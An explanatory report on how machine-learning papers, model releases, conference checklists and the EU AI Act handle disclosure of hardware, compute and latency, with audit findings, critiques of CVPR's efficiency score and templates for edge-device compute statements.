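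After correcting such defaults, Pape and colleagues still found differences of up to a few points from caching and rounding, enough to reverse a close ranking. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model 35.9% to 33.3% with the reference library but lost 35.4% to 35.9% with the engine LMDeploy. Pape and colleagues recommend rerunning a rival's model on the same engine as one's own if the rival's paper doesn't name its engine.

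In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) cite Epoch AI's finding that the accuracy of the language model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond ranged from roughly 0% to 85% across companies that offer it online. They attribute much of this variation to hardware, but the evidence doesn't support that, because the companies may also have used different engines, number formats, settings and limits on answer length. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score near 0% suggests that answers were cut off or in a form that couldn't be scored, which rounding is unlikely to cause. When Pape and colleagues repeated their tests on L40 GPUs, the largest gap between engines was 17.2 points, close to the 16.6 on the H100, so those gaps came mainly from the software.

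## How often papers report hardware and running time

To rerun a paper's method or estimate its speed on another machine, readers need to know which machine the paper used. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty language-processing papers in 2019 and found that 18% reported this. Later audits, which used language models to search thousands of papers, found that papers now name the GPU much more often but still rarely indicate how long it ran.

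### Language-processing papers since 2020

The largest of these audits, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, covers 13,921 papers from the main programs of the language-processing conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL from 2020 to 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper names a GPU model | about 30% | 57% | 49.6% |
| Paper names the model and the number of GPUs | about 15% | 49% | 38.5% |

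In 2020, about half of the papers that named a GPU also said how many they had used. By 2025, about 86% did.

The auditors had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read each paper in pieces of 3,000 characters. They left out the introduction and the related-work section, where authors often mention other people's hardware. To test the extraction, they annotated 400 papers by hand. It reached an F1 score of 0.93 for GPU names and 0.88 for name and number together. Most of the 400 papers came from EMNLP 2025, and their authors had stated on a checklist that they reported computing details. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how well the extraction works on older papers, or on papers that report nothing.

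The rates count some papers as non-reporters even though they disclose their hardware. A phrase like "80GB GPU" doesn't count as reporting because it could describe several chips. A cloud instance name doesn't count either, although a reader can look up which chips it uses. Most papers that name only Google's TPUs are also counted as non-reporters. In a side analysis, the auditors removed 167 papers that mentioned TPUs, and the number of papers naming a GPU fell only from 6,900 to 6,888. At least 155 of the 167, about 1% of the sample, must have been counted as naming no GPU.

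Papers that only query a commercial model through an API are probably a larger group. The audit doesn't count them separately, so the 43% of 2025 papers that name no GPU model include some that had none to report.

Reporting varies by venue. Among EMNLP papers, 54.8% named a GPU, compared with 50.2% at ACL, 31.1% at NAACL and 58.7% in Findings, a companion series for accepted papers outside the main program. Company involvement made no clear difference. After adjustment for year, venue, topic and type of collaboration, it changed the chance of naming a GPU by −0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to +2.7. Commercial secrecy is therefore probably not a major reason that papers at these conferences omit the GPU.

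The auditors also took 240 papers that reported GPU use, 15 from each conference and year, and looked for any indication of how much computing the work used. They found one in 92 papers (38.3%). They read only the passages that the extraction had picked out, so they could have missed a training time given elsewhere, such as in an appendix. But they also counted information too incomplete to calculate GPU-hours, such as the number of runs without their length.

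If that rate held for the whole sample, about 19% of papers (0.496 × 0.383) would name a GPU and give some sign of how much it was used. This estimate is rough because the check drew equally from conferences of different sizes, but it is still a better guide than the 57% for someone planning to repeat an experiment.

### Papers on foundation models

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report much lower rates in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. Foundation models are large models, such as GPT and Llama, that other people adapt to many tasks. From 34,828 papers accepted by eight conferences from 2022 to 2024, the group kept the 5,889 whose title or abstract contained terms such as "large language model". It added 751 papers that had been rejected by or withdrawn from the conference ICLR. Removing duplicates left 6,517. The group then used GPT-4o mini, a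 small OpenAI model, to search the PDFs. By the model's count, 24.22% of papers gave the GPU type, 16.51% the number of GPUs and 12.86% the "inference time".

The share of papers that report latency could be much lower than 12.86%. The prompt asked for any passage that contained GPU time, so a paper that gave only its training time would count toward that figure.

The other two figures appear twice in the paper, with different labels:

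| Number of papers | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,096 | GPU type (16.8%) | Number of GPUs (16.51%) |
| 1,608 | GPU memory (24.7%) | GPU type (24.22%) |

The first percentages are shares of the 6,517 unique papers. The second match a total of 6,640, the number before duplicates were removed. That difference is trivial, but the labels conflict. The second version seems more likely to be right, since the larger audit also found that more papers name a GPU than report how many they used.

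To test the extraction, Hao and colleagues surveyed the first authors of 312 papers and compared their answers with what GPT-4o mini had found.

| Item | Papers whose authors supplied it | Papers where the extraction missed it | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 59.7% |
| GPU type | 292 | 141 | 48.3% |
| GPU hours | 281 | 249 | 88.6% |

The figures in the third column, 172, 141 and 249, are almost certainly the numbers of papers in which the extraction missed each item, although the paper labels them as the numbers in which human readers found it. The paper gives the first row's share of misses as 59.7%, and 172 is 59.7% of 288. The other two rows fit the same pattern. The paper also says that the extraction found the number of GPUs in 116 papers, and 116 and 172 add up to 288.

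When the software finds no information, either the paper doesn't contain it or the software overlooked it. A count by human readers would distinguish the two, but the audit doesn't provide a usable one because its labels are mixed up. The software may have overlooked information because a single prompt asked 18 questions about each paper, on matters as varied as its funding and the cost of its data. The prompt's list of GPU types also left out common models such as the H100. The audit's rates are therefore best read as minimums.

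### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits include ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers from 2022 to 2024, but the share of papers that name a GPU is 49.6% in one and about 24% in the other. The years covered don't explain the gap, because most of the foundation-model papers date from 2024, when reporting should have been above its six-year average.

The choice of papers may partly explain this. Nearly half of the foundation-model papers deal mainly with inference, and some of those only query commercial models. The sample also includes general machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, where reporting habits may differ. Hao and colleagues observe higher rates at conferences that ask for these details.

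The rest of the gap probably comes from how software extracted the information from the papers. For language processing, the rates in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* are more trustworthy because annotators checked the software's output against the text of the papers. Hao and colleagues' comparison with authors' memories can't show whether the software extracted the information correctly.

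### What authors used and what their papers show

For 140 papers in the same survey, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the number the first author gave them. The first author reported more GPUs than the paper did in 65 cases (46.4%), the same number in 54 (38.6%), and fewer in 21 (15.0%).

Respondents gave innocent reasons for the extra GPUs. Some experiments did not appear in the final paper. Others had run on several clusters, and the authors had described only the set-up used for most of the experiments. A paper can therefore describe its main run accurately and still understate the computing used by the whole project, as with Strubell and colleagues' 4,789 training jobs.

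The 46.4% may be too high. The survey asked for the number of GPUs "that I used in this paper", which could mean the most in use at once or the total across all experiments. In addition, 21 authors reported fewer GPUs than their papers did, which suggests that some authors misremembered or that the extraction sometimes failed. If such errors were equally common in both directions, about 21 of the 65 higher answers would also be errors, leaving about 44 papers, or 31%, that reported too few GPUs.

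The respondents were also volunteers, whom the group recruited through university mailing lists and social media and offered a $20 gift card. Their papers seem unusually open about hardware. Judging by the misses in the table above, the extraction found a GPU type in at least 151 of the 312 papers (48%), twice the rate in the main sample. Papers by less open authors may leave out more than these do.

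A count of GPUs also doesn't measure how much computing went unreported. The survey included a question about how long each GPU ran, but the extraction found GPU hours in so few papers that a similar comparison would have relied on little data.

### Released models

Many people download a model without ever reading a paper about it. Ríos and colleagues examined the 4,000 most downloaded models, as of early May 2026, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. Their software searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper for signs of the chips used in training. It found none for more than 40% of the models. NVIDIA hardware showed up for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%, so less than a fifth had signs only of other manufacturers' chips.

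The true share that don't report training hardware is probably higher than the audit suggests, because the software treated any mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, as strong evidence of training on NVIDIA chips. A description page may mention CUDA only in its instructions for running the model. The search also made some errors in the other direction, because it didn't track a few manufacturers, such as Cerebras, and some Chinese developers disclose their hardware only in Chinese-language announcements.

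These rates aren't comparable with those for conference papers, because a sign of NVIDIA hardware could mean anything from a gaming card to a thousand H100s, while the language-processing audit required a specific hardware model. Closed machine-learning models may be no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for 38% of the closed ones, and Ríos and colleagues expect that the share whose developers disclosed it themselves is even lower.

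People who download a model usually care more about the hardware needed to run it than the hardware used to train it. Ríos and colleagues say that disclosure of inference hardware is just as poor, but they give no rate.

### Fields that aim at small devices

Reporting should be best where authors present efficiency as their contribution. *Efficiency and Temporal Reasoning in Transformer-Based Video Object Detection* (Keravnos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of networks that find objects in video by combining information from several frames. Each study had to propose a more efficient design, or one for limited hardware, and compare its efficiency with a baseline.

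Fewer than half of the studies gave latency, operation count and parameter count together, and power figures were rare. The review's own tables suggest even sparser reporting, with both a speed and an operation count for only four studies. Five studies have no hardware entry. Two of these, ClipVID and CGFA-Net, have frame rates of up to 39.3 and 33.0 frames per second. Both exceed the customary 30 for real-time video, but a reader can't tell which hardware reached those speeds.

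Of the 16 studies that name their hardware, 14 used only desktop or data-center GPUs. The other two, the drone detectors C2FDrone and TransVisDrone, also ran on a Jetson Xavier, an embedded board. Keravnos and colleagues consider these two the strongest evidence in the set on whether results carry over to other hardware.

Even careful reviewers can make mistakes when studies report speed in different units. The review's text gives the latency of a detector called FAQ as 9.2 to 12.3 milliseconds, but its table lists the same numbers as frames per second. If the table is right, each frame takes 81 to 109 milliseconds, and the detector is too slow for ordinary video.

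Many researchers hope to build electrochemical sensors, which detect substances such as glucose through electrical signals, into portable medical tests. In *Artificial Intelligence in Electrochemical Sensing* (2026), Saqib, Korotkova and colleagues reviewed 133 studies that use machine learning to interpret the signals. They counted only 7 to 10 (5% to 8%) that ran their model on a microcontroller or other embedded system. They classed about 21 as unsuitable for such devices and found that the remaining 102 to 105 did not address the question.

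The last two numbers are uncertain. Elsewhere the review counts 65 unsuitable studies, which would leave only about 60 that don't discuss deployment. The two groups also overlap, because the review's definition of "unsuitable" includes studies that don't discuss deployment. One person classified all the studies, and a second round gave nearly the same results, but that doesn't rule out a consistent misreading. The small number of embedded tests is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the review classified the other studies.

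Failing to report hardware is a minor fault for the simplest of these models. One study used a network with three inputs, six hidden units and one output, which has 31 parameters and fits on any microcontroller. Convolutional networks that read the raw signal need more memory and computation, and shrinking a network to fit can change its results. In one dopamine study, switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers reduced accuracy from 98.1% to 96.0%. The omission also seems to be part of incomplete reporting more generally, since 81 of the 133 studies didn't explain how they validated their models.

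Reviews in other fields provide less evidence of how often papers report hardware and running time. Yunganina Mamani and colleagues summarize 15 studies of parking-space detection and mention speeds above 40 frames per second, but they don't name the devices in that summary. Any reporting rate calculated from these studies would also be too high, because they scored 28 eligible studies on seven criteria, including one on details such as hardware, software and code, and dropped the 13 with the lowest scores.

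Sachin and Karthikeyan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, reviewed 91 studies of software that identifies medicines, some of it for use on phones. They conclude that prospective deployment and clinical testing remain limited. This is separate from whether papers report hardware details, because a team can time its software on a phone without giving it to a patient.

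### Edge claims that nobody has counted

None of these audits measured how often papers that claim a method suits a particular device also report testing it on that device. The reviews of video detection and electrochemical sensing come closest, but their totals include papers that may make no such claim. A video paper may claim that its method needs fewer operations than a rival without mentioning a Jetson, and a sensor paper may claim only that its method reads a signal accurately. The figures of 2 in 21 and 7 to 10 in 133 are therefore not failure rates for deployment claims.

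The three large audits also didn't count how many papers give the batch size, software versions or peak memory. A paper that names its GPU can therefore count as reporting its hardware in all three and still give a latency that readers can't interpret.

Researchers could audit this directly by drawing a random sample of papers with words such as "edge" or "real-time" in the abstract. Two readers would then record whether each paper claims that its method suits a type of device, whether it names a specific one and whether it reports a measurement made on it. If 400 of the papers made such a claim, the estimated share reporting such a measurement would have a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points.

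The hardware should be easy to annotate. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, two annotators working separately on 120 papers agreed on the GPU model in 91% of cases and on the number of GPUs in 87.5%. Annotators would probably agree less often on what counts as a claim, because many authors write only that a method "could" be useful on mobile devices.

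## What conferences and laws require

Many of the papers in these audits came from conferences that already ask authors about hardware and running time. Authors can usually decline to answer if they give a reason. The European Union's AI Act has similar requirements backed by fines, but it applies to companies' products and exempts research.

### Checklists in language processing

Language-processing conferences soon built versions of Dodge and colleagues' 2019 checklist into their submission forms. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* asks for a description of the computing infrastructure, the number of parameters, and each method's average runtime or estimated energy cost. For a hyperparameter search, it also asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. It doesn't specify whether "runtime" means training or inference, so an author can truthfully report training time and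 omit inference latency.

The current version is the *Responsible NLP Research checklist* from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that these conferences share. In item C1, authors state whether their paper reports the number of parameters, the total computational budget (in GPU-hours, for example) and the computing infrastructure. The budget should cover all experiments, including those that didn't lead to the published results, and can be an estimate if the exact figure is missing. This total is more useful than an average runtime for planning a similar project, but it may be less useful for someone who wants to run just one of the methods, because it doesn't show how long each method takes.

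Authors have to say which section of the paper contains the information if they answer "Yes", and give a reason or supply what is missing if they answer "No". Reviewers treat the answers as one factor, and ACL Rolling Review states that a "No" is not grounds for rejection. The organizers reject a paper without review only if it systematically gives neither sections nor reasons.

Item C1 combines questions about parameter count, GPU-hours and hardware. An author whose paper gives the parameter count and says that everything ran on A100s, but omits the GPU-hours, might answer "Yes" in good faith. A reviewer would notice the omission only by checking the section the author named.

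### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS papers include a checklist in the PDF, where authors state whether the paper gives the type of worker (CPU or GPU), memory and running time needed to reproduce each experiment. According to the instructions, authors should also report the compute used by each run, an estimate of the total, and whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because some runs failed.

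In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. It invites them to use the checklist as a tool but doesn't require them to verify each answer. The checklist stays in the final version of an accepted paper, so later readers can see a "no" and the reason for it.

Accepted papers must also include a funding statement that lists outside support from the previous 36 months, including computing hardware and cloud services. The statement can show that a company donated the GPUs, but not how many there were or how long they ran.

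### The CVPR form

In 2026 CVPR made a separate compute form mandatory for every submission, as a pilot. CVPR's form has five sections for authors to complete:

| Section | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CPU and GPU models, number of cores and GPUs, memory, storage, type of infrastructure | Mandatory |
| 2 | Results compared with the strongest baseline, compute for training and inference | Optional |
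| 3 | Compute for the whole project, including searches, ablations and failed experiments | Optional |
| 4 | Anonymized logs from Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs | Optional |
| 5 | Confirmation that the information is accurate | Mandatory |

CVPR estimates in its guidelines that the mandatory sections take about five minutes to complete. Authors who used several kinds of hardware enter the kind they used most and can describe the rest in a comments field.

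The hardware section of CVPR's form is mandatory, but CVPR later clarified that authors who can't or would rather not report their computing must still submit the form but can explain why instead of disclosing any hardware. CVPR lists lack of time, proprietary constraints, competitive considerations and institutional policies as possible reasons.

Reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them don't see the form. The guidelines say that only a separate committee reviews the data, while the clarification says that the program chairs, who run the review process, can see it. The organizers also promise to delete the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference, which took place in early June. These rules protect authors, but readers see the details only if authors also include them in the paper or its supplement.

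A 2026 CVPR workshop paper on object detection includes its compute reporting form in the published supplement. The form lists one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory on a shared cluster, and gives the system memory and storage as unknown. The fields for the accuracy comparison, training time, total compute and inference compute are blank. A form like this would roughly meet the main conference's minimum, even though it doesn't show how long the GPU ran.

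Section 2 of the form has a field for the inference compute per 1,000 instances. The example given is 0.5 hours, an average of 1.8 seconds of computing per image. On one GPU, the latency could be 1.8 seconds if images are processed singly or three minutes if they are processed in batches of 100. The form has no field for latency, inference batch size, peak memory, power or target device, so even a complete form would give the engineer with the camera very little information.

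### Problems with the efficiency score

CVPR offered three awards to encourage authors to complete the optional sections. Two of them, the "Efficient CVPR" badge and the "Compute Gold Star", went to efficient papers and required Sections 1 to 3. The third rewarded high-quality training logs and required all five sections.

The form measures efficiency by dividing the compute by the percentage improvement over the baseline:

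score = C / P, with P = 100 · |m − b| / b

C is the compute in hours or FLOPs, m is the new method's result and b is the baseline's. A lower score is better. In the form's example, a method takes 1,000 hours and lowers an image-quality error from 4.85 to 2.01. This 58.55% improvement gives a score of about 17 hours per percentage point.

P depends on the size of b, so the score changes if authors report error rates instead of accuracy. Suppose method A raises accuracy from 98% to 99% on one dataset, method B raises it from 80% to 88% on another, and each takes 1,000 hours.

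| Method | Hours per percentage point, scored as accuracy | Hours per percentage point, scored as error |
|---|---|---|
| A (98% to 99%) | 980 | 20 |
| B (80% to 88%) | 100 | 25 |

When Method A's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, its accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. That is a 50% improvement in error but a 1.02% improvement in accuracy, so A's score is 49 times higher when it is based on error. Scoring by error instead of accuracy also moves A from behind B to ahead of it. Authors filling in the form may choose the most relevant metric and are asked to explain their choice, so two honest groups could report the same result very differently.

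The score also ignores the baseline's compute. A method that matches the baseline's accuracy with a tenth of the computing has P = 0, so it gets no score, although many people would call such a paper the most efficient kind. The formula also leaves out the project's total compute. If a group spent 10,000 hours searching for settings that train in 100 hours, only the 100 would count.

If authors choose hours as the unit, faster chips improve the score. At equal utilization, training that takes 1,000 hours on A100s takes about 315 on H100s, going by the two chips' peak speeds with 16-bit numbers. A group that can afford the newer chips would look three times as efficient with the same method. Counting FLOPs avoids this, but the form's own example shows how easily such a count can go wrong. It suggests 4 × 10¹² FLOPs per forward pass, 50,000 training samples, 100 epochs and a training total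 of 1.2 × 10¹⁵. The form's formula gives

4 × 10¹² × 50,000 × 100 × 3 = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs,

which is 50,000 times as much, so whoever wrote the example probably left out the number of samples. An A100 at peak speed would finish 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations in about four seconds, while the example gives 800 hours as the same training run's time.

The award committee can correct for some of this because CVPR's guidelines allow it to use other criteria and to compare papers only within similar task categories. A simpler measure would be the compute each method needs to reach the same accuracy on the same dataset and hardware. That measure doesn't depend on whether authors count errors or correct answers, and a method that reduces compute without improving accuracy would still get credit.

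### Results of the CVPR pilot

CVPR's organizers wanted to find out how unequal researchers' computing resources are and whether compute is related to paper acceptance. They said that strong relationships could support government programs that give poorly equipped institutions more computing, or efforts to develop more efficient algorithms.

In its program booklet, CVPR (2026) promised to present highlights at the conference and a full report afterwards. According to a headline on CVPR's website, the 2026 program committee released a "Compute Report". The headline is dated October 28 without a year, so it may refer to the promised report or, if it is from 2025, to the launch of the form.

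*CVPR 2026 Recap*, a post by an attendee who writes as mlhonk (2026), reports that the main finding was a strong correlation between acceptance and the number of GPUs, but gives no figures. The post attributes the correlation to groups with more GPUs being able to run more experiments, which makes them more likely to find something that works.

This is plausible, but experience could produce the same pattern. According to mlhonk, CVPR accepted 4,071 of 16,092 submissions, or about 25%. Suppose half of the submissions came from experienced groups with many GPUs and had a 35% chance of acceptance, while the rest came from newer groups with few GPUs and had a 15% chance. The overall rate would be 25%, and papers with more GPUs would be accepted much more often, even if extra GPUs made no difference within either kind of group. To separate the two explanations, the organizers would need to compare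 papers from similar groups. The form has no question about a group's experience, so they would have to add this from other records before deleting the link between forms and papers.

CVPR's 2027 author guidelines don't mention the compute form in their list of changes or their summary of grounds for desk rejection. They now require the paper itself to include a statement on the use of language models, and the organizers will reject papers without one. The same approach would work for a short hardware statement.

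### An index for companies that release models

Companies often release models without submitting a paper to any conference. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores such companies on 100 indicators. One original indicator was whether the company disclosed how long inference takes for a clearly specified task on clearly specified hardware. Another covered the compute needed for inference. The 2025 edition combines the two as "benchmarked inference".

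Unlike the CVPR form, this indicator requires time and hardware to be reported together, but the company can choose both the task and the machine. The 2023 edition gives the example of generating 100,000 tokens, as 5,000 sequences of 20 tokens each, on eight A100s. If that took 10 seconds, a reader would know that the machine generates 10,000 tokens per second in bulk, but not how long one user would wait for the first token or for a 300-token answer.

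A company that gets a "no" on an indicator loses one point out of 100 and receives some bad publicity, so the index can expose secrecy but can't force companies to disclose anything. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the indicators and the group of companies also changed.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers hardware and computing in three places. Article 13 and Annex IV apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Annex XI applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

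| Provision | What the provider must document | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Computational and hardware resources the system needs | Organizations that use the system | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Annex IV | Hardware the system is meant to run on; resources used to develop, train, test and validate it | Authorities | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
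| Annex XI | Training compute (such as the number of FLOPs), training time, known or estimated energy use | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2, 2025 |

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to two later dates. The earlier date is for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. As of December 2026, Article 13 and Annex IV are therefore not yet binding. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

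Unlike the conference lists, Annex IV requires a description of the hardware the system is meant to run on. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the buyer similar information, so a company that sells applicant-ranking software will have to tell an employer what machine the software needs. Neither provision explicitly requires latency, though, so "a GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory" could be an adequate description without showing how long a ranking takes.

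Annex XI concerns training. The documentation it requires would give the AI Office much of what Sevilla and colleagues wanted for forecasting and regulation, but the public doesn't receive it because the authorities have to protect trade secrets. Providers of most free and open-source models don't have to provide it unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies in high-risk cases. A company cannot comply by answering "No" and explaining why in a comments field, as it could on a conference checklist.

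Most authors of conference papers have no such duties. The Act exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Most research models would also be too small to count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOPs, which would take about 220,000 GPU-hours on A100s at 40% utilization, compared with 576 GPU-hours for the earlier example of eight A100s running for 72 hours.

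The Act therefore doesn't require a university group to name a device when it publishes a detector and calls it suitable for edge devices. If a company later builds the detector into a high-risk product, the company must supply the information and may have to measure it from scratch.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

The most practical complaint is that reporting takes time. At five minutes each, the mandatory parts of the CVPR form would have taken about 1,340 hours in total for 16,092 submissions, or 33 weeks of full-time work for one person. Section 2 adds 10 to 15 minutes per paper, and more if the authors didn't keep records. But this is little time for each group compared with months of experiments, and a few minutes of reporting can save a reader days of failed attempts. Reporting is hardest to justify when nobody outside the conference can see the answers.

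Reconstructing the compute used by a whole project takes a lot of work, especially if a student has left or several groups shared a cluster, so ACL Rolling Review and CVPR accept estimates. Groups could automate most of this work with job logs if they knew before starting that they would need them.

Companies may also have trade secrets to protect. Competitors can estimate how much computing a commercial model took from its training hardware and running time, even if the company withholds utilization. They learn much less from the finished model's latency on a named device, which they could measure once the model was on sale. A rule could therefore let companies withhold training compute but still require hardware details for any speed they claim. The audit of language-processing papers suggests that secrecy isn't the main obstacle to reporting in that field.

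Reviewers who know what hardware a group had could also treat it unfairly. They might dismiss experiments on a single gaming card as too small, or hold a huge training run against a paper because few others could repeat it. Unusual hardware can also reveal the authors' employer to reviewers who aren't supposed to know it. CVPR avoids these problems by hiding the form from reviewers, but then they can't use it to check claims that a method is fast.

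Papers could disclose some hardware information during review and the rest after acceptance. Reviewers need to know which device produced a latency figure, because they can't judge a claim such as "real-time" without it. A measurement on a Jetson also reveals little about the group's wealth. Papers could add the project's total compute after acceptance, as they do with the funding statement at NeurIPS. Poorly equipped groups would still have fewer experiments, but reviewers wouldn't see the size of the budget.

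The complaint that checklists encourage box-ticking is harder to answer. Authors can answer "Yes" carelessly if nobody looks up the section they cite, and reviewers already have too much to read. Separate fields for the device, running time and number of runs would help, because an empty field is easier to notice than a vague paragraph. But authors can still leave out everything optional, as the workshop form with its blank fields shows. Checking a random sample of papers by hand would give authors a reason to answer carefully without adding work for every reviewer.

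### Whether mandates increase reporting

The most direct evidence comes from *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), in which Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analyzed 10,405 anonymous responses to the checklist that language-processing conferences introduced in 2020. They found evidence that papers reported more about efficiency and hyperparameters after its introduction. Submissions with more "Yes" answers were also accepted more often, but better reporting may not be the reason, because careful authors may both write better papers and document them better.

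Later audits are consistent with checklists improving reporting, but they can't confirm it. The share of language-processing papers that name a GPU nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, but large models also became far more common in that period, and more authors had GPUs to report. A checklist that took effect in 2020 could more easily explain an early jump than five years of growth. Hao and colleagues also found higher reporting rates at conferences that ask for hardware details, but those conferences differ in other ways, including the kinds of papers they publish.

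Voluntary reporting also makes it difficult to study how computing affects research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* had to base its main analyses of GPU capacity on the 5,360 papers that gave both a GPU model and a count. Its descriptive analyses also included papers that gave only a model, and counted each as using one GPU. If groups with very large or very small budgets are less likely to report them, the results could be misleading. A mandatory form would reduce that problem if few authors opted out.

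A conference could test a reporting mandate with a randomized experiment, as NeurIPS already does every year with parts of its review process. It could ask a random half of authors to fill in separate fields for hardware and running time, and give the other half the usual checklist. Readers who don't know which half a paper belongs to would then check whether the final version reports those details. With about 400 papers from each half, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 40% to 50%.

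## A worked example of writing and reviewing a compute statement

The conference forms have little room for evidence that a method suits a small device. Several reviews published in 2026 propose lists of what authors should report when they make that claim.

### Two templates compared

*From Biosignals to Bedside* (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026), a review of machine learning on wearable health monitors, proposes that papers include an "Edge Cost Card". The review of video detection by Keravnos and colleagues, mentioned earlier, proposes a shorter minimum set of fields. The last column of the table suggests which papers need each field.

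| Field | Edge Cost Card | Video-detection minimum set | Papers that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Board, processor, clock speed, memory, voltage, accelerator | Not listed | All |
| Software | Versions, compiler settings, number format, operations moved to the CPU | Not listed | All |
| Input | Sampling rate, window length, overlap | Resolution, frame sampling and batch size, as extra fields | All |
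| Model size | Storage | Parameter count, FLOPs | All |
| Reproducibility | Code, settings, model version, data split, timing script | Definition of the accuracy score | All |
| Training hardware and time | Not listed | Not listed | All |
| Latency | Median and 95th percentile, for the model and end to end; number of runs | Latency | Those that claim speed or fitness for a device |
| Peak memory | Buffers, activations and software | Peak memory | Those that claim fitness for a device |
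| Energy | Energy per inference, instrument, treatment of idle power | Power, for edge papers | Those aimed at battery-powered devices |
| Duty cycle | Schedule of sensing, computing and transmitting; method for estimating battery life | Not listed | Those that claim a battery life |
| Heat | Room temperature, case, length of run, throttling | Not listed | Those aimed at continuous use |

Neither list covers training, so an author who completes both still has to add the training hardware and GPU-hours. The shorter list also omits the device, although Keravnos and colleagues warn elsewhere that speed figures become "unanchored" without it. They want the field to agree on a few reference devices. Until it does, authors have to name the device they used.

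The Edge Cost Card has separate fields for the model's latency and the whole decision's latency, which can be very different. Oloko-Oba and colleagues cite a heart-rhythm detector that takes about 0.6 seconds to run on a microcontroller. If such a detector analyzed 10 seconds of signal at a time, it could not report an event at the start of a window until more than 10 seconds later.

The card has no field for the accuracy of the version that runs on the device. The checklist in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* partly fills this gap by including how well the compressed model recognizes rare diseases and how far its stated confidence can be trusted. Checklists can be hard to follow, however, even for the people who write them. This one calls for version numbers, but the paper's own example gives its software as "PyTorch 2.x".

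Claims about data-center training need other fields. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods that speed up the stage of training in which a language model generates practice answers. Its checklist includes the baseline's version, the unit of work, whether the speed-up applies to that stage or the whole run, and whether the headline figure is a maximum, mean or median.

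### How strong a claim the evidence supports

The table ranks five kinds of evidence for a deployment claim from weakest to strongest and gives an example of the strongest wording that each supports.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| Operation and parameter counts only | "The network is small, at 0.9 million parameters. Its speed is untested." |
| Timing on an unnamed machine | "On the machine we used, it took a quarter as long as the baseline." |
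| Timing on a named workstation | "It takes 8 ms per image on an RTX 4090. Its speed on smaller devices is untested." |
| Timing on a device in the right hardware tier | "It takes 42 ms per image on a Raspberry Pi 5, so similar boards may be fast enough for 15 images per second." |
| Timing on the target device under real load | "On this device, in its case, it keeps up with a camera at 15 frames per second for an hour." |

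Recent papers on plant diseases provide examples of nearly every level. Alemayehu, Ayalew and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Potato Plant Leaf Diseases using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a "lightweight" network with 446,787 parameters. They report 5.58 seconds of training per epoch but don't name the machine or give an inference time. Their table also swaps the parameter counts of two other networks, listing 2.3 million for VGG16 and 14.7 million for MobileNetV2. A reader can correct the counts, because both networks are well known, but can't tell whether the training times in the same rows are swapped too.

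*RTCB*, a paper on garlic diseases, relies only on parameter and operation counts to argue that its model suits phones and drones. The model has 4.19 million parameters but needs 11.19 billion operations per image. ResNet18, a standard network with 11.2 million parameters, needs only 1.82 billion multiply-adds for a 224 × 224 image. The garlic model therefore takes about three or six times as much computation, depending on whether its count treats a multiply-add as two operations or one, perhaps because it uses larger images.

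In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) report 4.27 milliseconds per image on a CPU they don't name, compared with 17.95 for MobileNetV2. That supports a claim that their network is about four times as fast on that CPU. They also give an order-of-magnitude estimate of about ten millijoules per inference, which they get by multiplying their latency by the few watts that a small device's CPU might draw. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* calls such a figure derived evidence, which is only as reliable as its weakest input. The time and the power may be for different chips. If the timed CPU was a desktop model, a low-power chip would probably take longer and use more energy than they estimate.

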